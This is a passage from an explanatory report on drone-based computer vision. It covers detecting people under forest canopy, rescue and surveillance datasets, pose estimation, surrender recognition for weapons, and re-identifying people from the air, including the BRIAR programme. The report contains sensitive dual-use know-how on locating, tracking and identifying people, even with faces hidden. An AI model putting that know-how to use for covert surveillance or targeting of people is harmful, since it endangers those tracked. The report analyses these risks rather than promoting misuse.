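Flying lower or using a better camera does not help much if a tree is in the way. One remedy is airborne optical sectioning, in which a drone takes many thermal pictures along its path and software combines them. The leaves shift from picture to picture and blur away, while the ground stays sharp. In a 2021 test, this method found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert, which Venkat and Anjali call the strongest result they know of for people under forest canopy. But the drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people had to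 keep still and be warmer than their surroundings. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) does something similar with an ordinary colour camera. Its method reached an AP of 80.5 out of 100, against 92.2 for the thermal method, counting only people whom the reconstruction had at least partly uncovered. Laser scanners are another option. *WiSAR3D*, by Shrout, Nizan and colleagues, offers a dataset of aerial scans in which each laser pulse can return several echoes, some from beneath the foliage.

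Darkness is a bigger problem for colour cameras. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors on rescue images and tested them on pictures degraded to imitate bad conditions. On one dataset, their YOLO model found 89% of people in clear conditions, 86% in heavy rain, 39% in smoke and 6% in dust. When they cut the light to about a twentieth, as at dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone. In 300 real night-time drone pictures, the YOLO model found 2 of 759 people, but these were city scenes unlike its training images, so darkness may not be the only cause.

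Thermal cameras record heat instead of light, so they work at night. They work less well when the ground is as warm as a body, and they don't see through leaves any better than the eye does. On HIT-UAV, a set of thermal drone images, Venkat and Anjali's YOLO model found 54.5% of people in recordings it had not been trained on, with about one false alarm every seven frames.

### Rescue datasets and surveillance datasets

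In *ForestPersons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare the main public datasets of people seen from drones with their own, which shows volunteers standing, sitting and lying in Korean forests. They filmed the volunteers with handheld and tripod cameras at heights of 1.5 to 2 metres to imitate a small drone flying between the trees. The accuracy figures below are AP at an IoU of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. Every row uses the same type of detector, trained on the dataset in that row. A dash means that they did not report this test.

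| Dataset | Purpose | Images | People marked | AP on its own test images | AP on ForestPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | Rescue | 1,600 | 3,194 | 70.8 | 0.3 |
| SARD | Rescue | 1,981 | 6,532 | 90.8 | 7.8 |
| WiSARD | Rescue | 44,588 | 74,204 | 51.7 | 29.0 |
| ForestPersons | Rescue | 96,482 | 204,078 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| VisDrone | Surveillance | 10,209 | 147,747 | – | – |
| Okutama-Action | Detecting people and actions | 77,365 | 524,649 | – | – |

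VisDrone is the standard benchmark for general drone vision. Its images show Chinese cities and countryside from heights of up to about 100 metres, with both people and vehicles labelled. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) reports that 69% of the objects in VisDrone's validation images are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Scores are low as a result. *Attention from Above* (2026) reports an average precision of 30.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for a detector that takes text queries, averaged over ten object classes.

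The high scores on rescue data also warrant some caution. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images in one public version of HERIDAL were exact copies of training images. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) took a detector that had done well on HERIDAL and ran it on footage from a real search in Japan. It labelled tree limbs and rocks as people and missed members of the search team.

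VisDrone has about 14 people per image, mostly upright and in the open, while HERIDAL has two, surrounded almost entirely by rock and scrub. Rescue datasets also include more people who are lying down or half hidden, and the poses in the training data can affect accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained a YOLO model only on standing people, its AP, averaged over stricter IoU limits, was 60 for standing people and 46 for people lying down. Training on all poses raised both to about 65, although it also added more training images.

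However, viewpoint seems to matter more than purpose. A detector trained on people in ordinary COCO photographs scored 66.9 on ForestPersons, far above detectors trained on any of the aerial rescue sets. One trained on CityPersons, a set of street scenes taken from a car, scored 15.1. Kim and colleagues did not test a model trained on VisDrone, so their results don't show how well surveillance data would prepare a model for rescue.

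Developers do not separate the two purposes either. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) presents its method as a baseline for both rescue and surveillance drones. Singapore's defence ministry funded *DroneAudioset* (2025), a collection of sound recordings for locating people during rescues.

### Searching a forest by typing a word

Anyone who wants to find people in a forest can also type "person" into an open-vocabulary detector instead of training a model. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same Korean institute, measured how well this works. A rescue team might search only for a person, or for a person and anything they may have dropped, and the study tested whether the extra words change which people the detector finds.

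They combined 10,553 test images from ForestPersons with 4,427 from ForestBelongings, a new dataset of clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags lying in forests. The 14,980 images contain 20,895 marked people. They ran four downloadable detectors zero-shot, then fine-tuned each on a single graphics card for one epoch (one pass through the training images). Fine-tuning froze most of the original weights and trained small additions to them. The table gives AP for people, averaged over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

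| Detector | Zero-shot, "person" only | Zero-shot, person and belongings | Fine-tuned, person and belongings | Hours of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 56.5 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 4.5 |
| GLIP | 48.6 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 7 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 8 |

With all the categories named, zero-shot AP for people was between 54 and 58. For comparison, the best detector trained specifically on ForestPersons reached 66.3 on that dataset's test images. Fine-tuning noticeably helped GLIP and GroundingDINO but added only about one point to the other two. For OWLv2, that gain is smaller than the variation between training runs.

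The wording of the query sometimes had a large effect on the results. Replacing "person" with "hiker" cut GLIP's zero-shot score from 57 to 22, while the other three models' scores barely changed. OWLv2 scores each word separately, so adding belongings to the query had almost no effect on how well it found people. When the query named other things as well as people, zero-shot OmDet-Turbo missed up to 36% of the people it had previously found at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Fine-tuning reduced that loss to about 2%.

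The detectors differed much more in false alarms than in AP. On 4,400 images without a person, with all categories named and a threshold of 0.25, zero-shot GLIP drew 91,457 boxes labelled "person", or about 21 per image. OmDet-Turbo drew 2,642, GroundingDINO 1,467 and OWLv2 none. After fine-tuning, GLIP drew 3,172, OmDet-Turbo 1,375, GroundingDINO 301 and OWLv2 216. OWLv2 had no zero-shot false alarms partly because its scores were low in general. It gave none of the 20,895 real people a confidence as high as 0.5. When the query was only "person", most false alarms from GroundingDINO and OmDet-Turbo overlapped with belongings, such as a jacket on the ground.

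Fine-tuning on rescue images added between 1 and 11 points for people. For belongings, it raised average AP from between 4 and 18 to between 37 and 55. The downloaded models could therefore already do most of the work of finding people in a forest, and the rescue data mainly added the ability to find belongings such as a lost glove. Withholding such data would reduce accuracy more for rescuers than for an attacker, although both benefit from the fall in false alarms. This is an inference by this report, as Kim and colleagues draw no conclusion about dual use from their figures. The images show volunteers in ordinary clothes, filmed from about head height, so the scores may not hold for camouflaged soldiers or for a drone above the trees.

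### Drones that follow their owner

Many consumer drones can follow and film a skier or cyclist. Some early models, such as AirDog, followed a radio tracker on the owner's wrist. DJI's Phantom 4, released in 2016, used its camera instead. The user selected a person on a phone screen, and the drone kept that person in view by tracking them from one video frame to the next.

Replacing wrist trackers with cameras removed a safeguard, though probably nobody had thought of it as one. A drone that follows a tracker can only follow somebody who is wearing it, while a drone with a camera can follow anyone in view, whether or not they have agreed. The older design kept following a user separate from targeting other people, but it was less convenient and could not frame a shot as well.

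Armies also use drones that can follow people. The American company Skydio built its first drone, the R1 of 2018, around following people. In 2022 the US Army chose Skydio's X2D for short-range reconnaissance, and the next year the company stopped selling to consumers. Armies on both sides in Ukraine fly DJI's Mavic drones, which also have a follow function. This does not show that soldiers use the function to pursue people, since a reconnaissance drone is useful without it.

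### What a searcher needs and a hunter does not

A rescue team wants to find everyone in an area, or to be confident that nobody is there. Missing a person is especially serious because a frame with no detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed. The team may wrongly rule out a valley and never return to search it. An attacker who will accept any victim does not need to confirm that a valley is empty, or to detect lost items such as gloves.

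Searchers can tolerate many false alarms, but only as many as somebody has time to check. Venkat and Anjali's best system for rescue images made 0.64 false detections per frame, which at two frames a second would be about 77 a minute for each drone. Many of these would be repeated detections of the same object, such as a rock, which simple tracking can merge into one alert.

Compared with a rescuer, someone hunting a person mainly needs to follow them live as they move, keeping the right label on them through crowds and behind trees. Finding most lost hikers doesn't require this. If a drone reports positions a minute late, a person who is walking will have moved about 84 metres, but a person with a broken leg will still be where the drone saw them. A rescue product could therefore show a delayed map of possible finds and leave out live tracking. This would not suit searches at sea, where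 people drift. These limits would also have to be built into the product, because anyone who has the model's weights can add a tracker.

Delay does not protect people who keep still, and they are also the people for whom rescue is hardest to separate from targeting in the model. In Venkat and Anjali's flights, a person in a bright vest was among the YOLO model's top detections in up to 100% of frames at 90 metres. The same person, keeping still in earth-coloured clothes, was among the top detections in at most 7.5% of frames at 60 metres and above. A conscious hiker can wave or put on something bright, so rescuers most need better detection for those who cannot, such as an unconscious walker in a brown jacket, half under a tree. On camera, that walker looks much like a hiding soldier.

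## Pose estimation: reading what a body is doing

Pose estimation locates joints inside the box around a person, which helps show whether someone lying under a tree is asleep, hurt or aiming a rifle. The box alone does not show this. Most systems locate the 17 points that annotators marked in the COCO photographs: the nose and both eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles.

### Locating the joints

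The usual method produces one heat map per joint, a grid laid over the picture with a number in each cell for how likely the joint is to be there. Training works as it does for a detector, except that annotators click on joints instead of drawing boxes. Software draws a small blob around each click, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its map and that blob. When the trained model is used, software takes the cell with the highest value in each map as the joint's location and discards it if the value is too low. Some models, including recent versions of YOLO, skip the maps and output coordinates directly, though *RSPose* (2025) notes that heat maps have generally been more accurate.

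When several people are in view, the software can run a person detector first, then crop the image around each person and look for 17 joints in each crop. Alternatively, it can first find every wrist, elbow and knee in the whole picture, then group them into bodies. *LGM-Pose* (2025) describes the person-first method as more accurate, and the joints-first method as fast but weak in crowds and where people appear at very different sizes.

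*FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) used the person-first order on a drone. The onboard computer took 13 milliseconds to detect people and 6.5 to locate one person's joints. If it handled people one at a time, a group of 20 would take about 143 milliseconds, or seven frames a second. The detector's mistakes also affected the pose estimates. When the camera pointed steeply down, the detector frequently left an outstretched arm outside the box, so the pose model's input didn't include the hand.

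To score a predicted pose, researchers use object keypoint similarity (OKS), which does for joints what IoU does for boxes. *YOLO26* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

OKS = average over the marked joints of exp(−d² ÷ 2s²k²).

Here d is the distance in pixels between the predicted and true joint, s is the square root of the area the person covers, and k is a tolerance that differs by joint. For a person in a box 50 by 100 pixels, s is about 71. COCO's tolerances are 0.05 for an eye, 0.124 for a wrist and 0.214 for a hip, so a five-pixel error scores 0.37 at the eye, 0.85 at the wrist and 0.95 at the hip. A pose counts as correct if its OKS exceeds a threshold, and AP is then calculated as it is for boxes.

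Because OKS is an average, a pose can score well even when the joints that matter most are wrong. If a model puts both elbows and both wrists completely in the wrong place and the other 13 joints exactly right, the pose scores 13/17, or 0.76. It passes at a threshold of 0.5 and even at 0.75, although nobody could tell from the pose whether the person's hands were up or down.

Scores are lower on aerial images. On UAV-Human, the largest set of drone images with marked joints, Farooq and colleagues raised AP from an earlier system's 56.9 to 73.2. About two thirds of that gain came from switching to a newer model, before any training on aerial images. Their best model was too large to run on the drone, and the smaller one they flew scored 65.8. It had trouble with camouflaged people and people standing close together, and it confused left and right more often on thermal images.

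### From poses to actions and gait

A pose of 17 joints is 34 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each joint. Software usually subtracts the position of the hips and divides by the length of the torso, so that the numbers do not depend on where the person stands or how far away they are. One second of video at 30 frames per second gives 1,020 numbers. A classifier trained on labelled clips turns them into a probability for each action, such as "waving" or "falling". The sequence matters because single frames are ambiguous. A raised arm that swings from side to side is probably a wave, and one that comes down fast may be a blow.

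*UAV-GESTURE* (2019) tested this kind of recognition on video from a hovering drone. Ten people performed 13 of the signals that ground crews use to direct aircraft, and the baseline method identified the signals with 91.9% accuracy. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group partly funded the work.

Software can also measure gait from the same numbers. The distance between a walker's ankles grows and shrinks with every step. From this and the other joints, it can calculate the step rate, stride relative to leg length, knee bend and any difference between left and right. *RePose* (2026), which presents a rehabilitation system, notes that doctors can use such measurements in diagnosis and physical therapy. People also differ in how they walk, so a network can turn clips of a walker into a gait embedding that helps to recognise that person without using their face. Reducing video to stick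 figures therefore doesn't make people anonymous, even though it removes faces and clothing.

### Falls, machines and kerbs

In a typical fall, the hips drop to the floor within a second or so, the torso goes from upright to flat, and the person stays down. A care home's alarm can look for that sequence, but false alarms are a problem because people sit and lie down far more often than they fall. Suppose a resident falls twice a year and sits or lies down 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. A detector that mistakes 1% of those movements for falls raises 73 false alarms a year. Waiting a minute to see whether the person gets up would prevent many of them. The alarm needs only the last minute or two of poses, so a manufacturer can delete the rest and keep no record of anyone's gait.

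Pose estimation helps around machinery because the position of a hand matters more than that of the whole body. An operator stands beside a press all day, so a press that stopped whenever a person's bounding box came near would never run, but one that stops when a wrist nears the blade can work. Many factories instead use a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening that stops the machine when anything breaks them. It can't recognise what broke the beams, so it is useless for finding people anywhere else. The safety use is therefore fully separable from targeting where a light curtain is enough, which is not the case where people and mobile robots share a floor.

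Pose estimation can warn a car about a pedestrian earlier than tracking can. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb isn't moving, so tracking has no speed to extrapolate, but a lifted foot or a forward lean may show that she is about to step out, and the direction of her head suggests whether she has seen the car. Even half a second of extra warning matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. But she may also lean forward and then wait, so a car that braked hard for every lean would stop needlessly. A carmaker could keep the estimated joint positions inside the system and output only the probability that the pedestrian will cross, which would be of little use to an attacker.

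Robots that take orders from gestures need to know a person's pose. In a simulated cargo pickup, Farooq and colleagues flew their system to work out where a person was pointing. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) provides 3,312 examples of 12 signals that firefighters and other rescuers could use to direct a ground robot. For example, raised hands mean "I need help", and hands raised with the palms crossed overhead mean the operation is finished.

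### Eye in the Sky

Eight years earlier, Singh, Patil and Omkar had interpreted raised limbs differently in *Eye in the Sky* (2018), which presented a drone system for picking out violent people in public places. According to The Wire Science, Singh got the idea after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing and hoped that detecting violent or suspicious behaviour early could prevent injuries.

The team photographed 25 volunteers, aged 18 to 25, from a small drone at heights of two to eight metres. The volunteers acted out punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting and strangling. The 2,000 pictures contain 10,863 human figures, nearly half of them labelled "violent". A detector trained on COCO found 97% of the figures, and a second network located 14 points on each body. The software measured the angles between the limbs, and a classifier sorted each figure into one of the five violent acts or "neutral".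 The system analysed single pictures, so it could not use movement to identify the acts.

The system was right 94.1% of the time with one violent person in the picture, 90.6% with two, 88.3% with three, 87.8% with four and 84.0% with five. DroneLife (2018) reported 79% for a scene with ten people, but the paper's own table stops at five. Shooting was the hardest act to recognise, at 82%. That may be partly because the network placed wrists within five pixels of their true position only about 60% of the time.

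These figures probably overstate how well the system works. Singh and colleagues divided the cut-out images of people at random between training and testing, so the same actors, sometimes from the same photograph, could appear in both. Real crowds also contain few violent people. Suppose ten people in a crowd of 10,000 are fighting, and the system flags 94% of them and 6% of everyone else. It would flag about nine fighters and 600 bystanders.

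Defense One's *This Is the Week that the Drone Surveillance State Became Real* (2018) reported the objections at the time. The mathematician David Sumpter wrote that the algorithm had only learned to classify people "with their hands or legs in the air as violent". Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, called the research flawed and a sign of a wider ethical crisis in AI. Sumpter's criticism is more useful for judging pose estimation in general. The label comes from what the actors were told to pretend, so it can be wrong even when the limb angles are correct.

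Later work has improved pose measurement without solving that problem. The 2018 system sent its pictures to Amazon's servers and processed five frames a second with ten people in view. Farooq and colleagues' model runs on the drone, is meant for heights up to 40 metres and takes about 20 milliseconds for one person. It has no category for violence, but anyone could attach a classifier like Singh's to its output.

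### Recognising people whom the law protects

On a battlefield, raised hands may mean surrender, and a weapon that cannot recognise them may kill someone the attacker must spare. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, summarises the rule that attackers must spare anyone who is in their power, is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Lawyers call such people hors de combat, "out of the fight". Pose can therefore supply evidence that a person detector lacks about whether someone is a lawful target.

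Soldiers already surrender to drones. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, traces the practice to a Russian conscript who followed a Ukrainian Mavic out of his trench in 2023, and credits a Ukrainian hotline with arranging more than 4,000 surrenders through drone guidance. United24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* gives the defence minister's count for the winter of 2026. Both figures come from one side of the war. The minister said human operators kept the soldiers in view and guided them in, and DroneXL reports that some drones carried loudspeakers and microphones. A weapon acting alone would have to judge mostly from posture whether a soldier was surrendering.

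Engineers have proposed such a check for more than a decade. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) includes a rule under which a weapon continuously tracks a surrendered target but does not attack it. Galliott and Scholz propose a narrower system, which they call MinAI. People choose the targets, and the software's only role is to block an attack when it recognises a protected symbol or a sign of surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates these recognition problems as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example, red crosses on a field hospital, is at the easy end.

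Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, give the fullest account of how a weapon could use pose estimation to recognise protected people. Writing from German armed forces institutions, they cite a case in Ukraine in which a drone dropped grenades on a soldier who seemed to be injured. They suggest collecting drone footage from the internet and military archives, labelling the people in it as protected or not, and training a model on their postures. The weapon could then alert its operator, withhold its load or abort. They did not build or test the model. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, reported that a military vision system could detect whether people were standing or lying down, or had their hands raised as if surrendering, but gave no accuracy figure.

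### Why a raised arm is not enough

DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, points out that the law does not comprehensively define the signals of surrender. A soldier may drop a rifle, wave a shirt, or stop and kneel. The 17 joints include no fingers, so a pose does not show an open palm or a grenade, and it does not show blood either. The law protects a wounded man but not a sniper, yet the two may have the same pose when the wounded man is lying on his front.

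The view from above makes this worse. At 100 metres, the 4K camera described earlier gives about 27 pixels per metre. A forearm and hand raised straight up in surrender, some 45 centimetres long, span about 12 pixels from the side, 6 when the camera looks down at 60 degrees, and almost none from directly overhead, so the gesture is hardest to detect from a drone approaching from above. Smoke, trees and trench walls can hide even more of the body.

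Training data would be hard to get. Volunteers can act out surrender, as Singh's actors did violence, but people under fire may behave differently. Hinck and colleagues took their example pictures from YouTube, where the available footage depends largely on what fighters want to publish. Someone would also have to decide whether a motionless man in a blurred clip was wounded, dead or hiding, often with no way to find out.

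Fighters could also exploit the check. If troops learned that raised hands stop a drone, some would raise their hands and then keep fighting. Hinck and colleagues say a system must distinguish protected people from soldiers lying in ambush, but do not show how to do this from posture. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that AI systems are especially likely to fail when opponents try to deceive them. False surrenders are less dangerous to drone operators than to infantry, though, because a deceived soldier may die, while the operators lose a chance to attack and perhaps the drone.

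The threshold formula for braking applies here too. If killing a surrendering person is ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, the weapon should hold fire whenever the probability of surrender exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. It would then hold fire on many soldiers who were only climbing or carrying a load, and its users would want the threshold raised, as drivers do with cars that brake too readily.

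*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics treat reliability as a single, simple measure. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that machines can never recognise surrender, because a system might do so reliably at ten metres in an open field and badly over a trench. For the same reason, a maker cannot use results from the open field to justify using the system over a trench.

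### Fewer deaths or easier attacks

The effect of the safeguard depends on what it is added to or replaces. Suppose 100 people try to surrender to weapons that have no check, and all die. A safeguard that recognises 80 of those surrenders leaves 20 deaths. Armies would have to use such weapons more than five times as often before deaths exceeded 100. Suppose instead that a human operator would have spared 90 people. Replacing the operator with the safeguard doubles the deaths from 10 to 20. Keeping both would leave two deaths if their mistakes were unrelated, though both would probably fail on the same dark or blurred video.

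The numbers are invented, but they show why the purpose of the safeguard matters. A safeguard that only vetoes attacks a person has already chosen, as in Galliott and Scholz, can prevent attacks but not cause them, unless its presence makes people more willing to order them. Using the safeguard to justify letting a weapon choose people by itself may lead to more deaths. Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, comes close to this second use. He runs an association that campaigns for surrender recognition, and argues that when machines act faster than people can think, a built-in check may be the only one that works in time. He doesn't claim that the law requires it. But the speed is partly a design choice, and a slower weapon would give a person time to look.

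An operator may also take the absence of a warning as permission. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, call this an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no signal. They also warn that sharing a decision with a machine can ease an operator's conscience. According to the ICRC's *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded* (2024), systems that distance soldiers from the battlefield also make it easier to decide to kill.

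Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether on-screen labels affect decisions to shoot. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets short acted scenes in which somebody produced a weapon or a harmless object, and asked them to choose whether to shoot. Some scenes carried a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no significant effect. In one set of clips, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. When the person holding it wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the fitted model's estimate was that 32% of decisions were correct, compared with 94% when the person held a rifle. Correct labels did not significantly improve the cadets' decisions.

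The labels named objects, and none concerned surrender. The cadets also knew that labels could be wrong, and only 27 of them saw the blurred version, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a warning would save many people if operators trust what they see themselves. A veto that blocks the attack would not depend on their attention, but every mistaken veto would stop them from attacking a lawful target.

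The safeguard can also help with targeting. A model that outputs the probability that someone is protected also gives, by subtraction, the probability that they are not. Hinck and colleagues describe the task as recognising combatants and excluding everyone else. Using the model to choose targets would endanger civilians, since a farmer walking to his field shows neither surrender nor injury. Its training footage, which shows hundreds of soldiers filmed from drones and labelled as fighting or not, would interest anyone building a weapon. A maker can limit this by sealing the model inside the weapon so that it outputs only "stop", but whoever trains it still has the footage and the weights.

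Whoever controls the software can also switch off the check for surrender. Hinck and colleagues note that a side could do this and blame a fault. Nardacci wants each system to be tested independently, before an army buys it, to see how many surrenders it recognises. This would at least provide a measurement instead of assurances, but it would not show whether someone changed the recognition threshold afterwards.

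## Re-identification: recognising the same person again

Re-identification software is meant to determine whether a man limping past one camera is the same man who limped past another an hour ago. A pose estimate can show that he is limping, but not whether he is the same man.

### From a picture to a distance

A detector first cuts the person out of the frame. A neural network then turns the cropped picture into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The shorter the distance between two embeddings, the more likely both pictures show the same person. Most of the people the network will compare were not in its training pictures, so it has to learn to tell people apart by general features such as build, clothes and hair, while ignoring differences in lighting and camera angle.

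A common way to teach it this is the triplet loss, which *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* (2021), a survey, describes step by step. Each training example has three pictures: an anchor, a second picture of the same person (the positive) and a picture of somebody else (the negative). With d for distance and m for a margin that the developer chooses, the loss is

loss = max(0, m + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative)).

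Suppose two pictures of Anna are 0.3 apart, one of them is 0.5 from a picture of Ben, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Ben's picture is further away than Anna's second picture, but not by the full margin, so training adjusts the weights to pull Anna's pictures together and push Ben's away. Once the distances are 0.25 and 0.6, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. Many triplets reach that point early, because a man in a red coat is easy to tell from a woman in a white dress. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017) argues that training soon stalls unless developers select hard triplets, such as those with two strangers in similar coats.

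The loss depends only on the gap between the two distances. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (2019) points out that distances of 1.3 and 1.5 also give a loss of 0.1. A model can therefore rank Anna's pictures correctly even though no fixed distance reliably means "same person". This is a problem when the person may not be in the stored collection.

### Scoring a search

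To look for Anna, an operator supplies a picture of her, called the query. The software measures the query's distance to every picture in a stored collection, called the gallery, and lists them from nearest to furthest. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first picture in the list shows the right person. Rank-20 accuracy is the share for which at least one of the first 20 pictures does. Mean average precision (mAP) takes every picture of the person into account. It applies the average precision calculation used for detectors to each query's list, then averages over all queries.

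Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of Anna and three of Ben.

| Query | Positions of the right pictures in the list | First result right? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 10 | Yes | (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) ÷ 3 = 0.60 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | No | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) ÷ 3 = 0.64 |

Rank-1 accuracy is 50% and mAP is 0.62. Ben's search has the higher average precision, although its first result is a stranger. Rank-1 matters most to someone who needs a single sighting, while someone reconstructing where a person went all day needs every sighting, and therefore a high mAP.

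Re-identification models score highly when matching people between ground cameras. *DPM++* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.1% and an mAP of 91.2% on Market-1501, a set of 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people from six cameras at Tsinghua University. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), a comparison of models, describes these pictures as relatively clear and the test as easier than a newer one with 15 cameras. The test also guarantees that the person is in the gallery. In a real search, the person may be absent, and the software will still rank somebody first.

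### Matching a drone's view with a ground camera's

A drone may film the top of a person's head while a street camera films the face and legs. *Aerial-Ground Person Re-ID* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for matching people between the two views, with pictures of 388 people from one ground camera and one drone at 15 to 45 metres. *HiHR* (2026) reached a rank-1 accuracy of 86% on that dataset when searching the ground pictures for a person seen from the air. The same method reached only 47% on LAGPeR, which has 4,231 people and 21 cameras. The drones in LAGPeR flew at 20 to 60 metres, according to *View-Aware Semantic Alignment for Aerial-Ground Person Re-Identification* (2026), so height alone probably does not explain the drop. LAGPeR also has more people, which makes lookalikes more likely, and more cameras, which add combinations of angle and light.

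*AG-VPReID* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of height. Its dataset contains 6,632 people, filmed on a campus over 20 days with drones, fixed cameras and wearable cameras.

| What the software matched | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two ground cameras, same clothes | 91.5% |
| Two ground cameras, different clothes | 83.7% |
| Drone at 15 m and ground camera | 80.7% |
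| Drone at 30 m and ground camera | 79.0% |
| Drone at 80 m and ground camera | 67.6% |
| Drone at 120 m and ground camera | 53.0% |

The figure for changed clothes is rough because it comes from only 14 people, recorded in different outfits across several days. Their faces were blurred to protect their privacy, which suggests that body, clothing and movement are enough for most of these matches. Blurring the faces in a video therefore does little to stop someone tracking a person through it.

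Results are much worse when height, distance and a change of clothes are combined. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest using video of 371 people in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. The organisers filmed each person from the ground and then twice from a drone, in different outfits, at heights of 5.8 to 120 metres and horizontal distances of up to 120 metres. The best of ten teams put the right person first in 37.8% of searches from air to ground. Averaged over the teams, mAP fell from 33% at low altitude to 18% at very high altitude. The organisers expect about 10 to 15% in the worst case, which combines very high altitude, a view from straight above and long range. A few months later, *Scale-Aware Vision-Language Adaptation for Extreme Far-Distance Video Person Re-identification* (2026) raised the rank-1 figure from 37.8% to 41.4%, mainly with a larger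 model and adjustments to its training.

An operator who follows people from high up will therefore lose many of them if the software works alone. But the right person was among the first ten results in about three quarters of the contest winner's searches, and a human can check ten pictures quickly. Darkness may not offer much protection for long either, because *AG-VPReID.VIR* (2025) provides video for matching people between drones and ground cameras when one films in colour and the other in infrared.

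### BRIAR: recognising people from a kilometre away

The US government has funded research on recognising people at longer ranges. In March 2022, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR). ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022) describes its aim as recognising or identifying people from drones, at great distances and through air turbulence, for the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. Seven teams won full research contracts and two won narrower ones. A US Army research centre was among the testers.

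IARPA, which funds research for the agencies, ran the programme. Its summary, *BRIAR* (2025), gives a start date of November 2021 and a length of 48 months. The intended missions it lists are counterterrorism, border security, and protecting infrastructure, transport and military forces, but not finding lost or injured people. By June 2025 two main teams remained, Michigan State University and the company Systems & Technology Research. Michigan State's share was $12 million over four years, according to the university's *MSU researchers receive $12 million grant for drone biometric recognition system*.

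BRIAR's search is technically almost the same as re-identification, but it goes further because its galleries hold people enrolled under controlled conditions. If the operator stores a name with each gallery picture, a match supplies the name.

An early system, described in *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (Huang, Kathirvel and colleagues, 2023), placed the right person among the first 20 results in 75% of searches at distances of up to 500 metres. There were 100 people to find, and the gallery held 444 others. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the Michigan State team's later system, FarSight, which combines face, gait and body shape. The BRIAR recordings were taken from up to 1,000 metres away and include footage from drones at up to 400 metres. The figures below cover the harder recordings,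 taken from far away or from above.

| Test | Face visible | Face hidden or too blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that two recordings show the same person, with one false match per 1,000 pairs of strangers | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Right person among the first 20 results | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Misses someone who is in the gallery, with false alarms for 1% of people who are not | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Gait alone reached a rank-20 accuracy of 90.6% when faces were unusable, up from 48.6% in the team's first system. Covering one's face therefore offers much less protection against recognition at a distance than it did a few years ago.

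The result in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the software chose 20 people from a gallery of about 900. The third row is closer to a watchtower's task. Suppose 10,000 people walk past in a day and one of them is on a watch list. With faces visible, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and have a 55% chance of spotting the person on the list. Liu and colleagues also report an independent test by NIST, the US standards institute, on an easier gallery. In that test, FarSight missed 32% of enrolled people, the other remaining BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%.

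IARPA tightly restricted access to the recordings. *GaitFace* (2026), which introduces an alternative dataset, says these restrictions prevent many academic, foreign and commercial users from obtaining BRIAR. The methods are public, however, and Liu and colleagues describe theirs in detail. Another group would need its own recordings to reproduce the results, a real obstacle but not one that would stop a government.

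### DukeMTMC, a dataset that outlived its withdrawal

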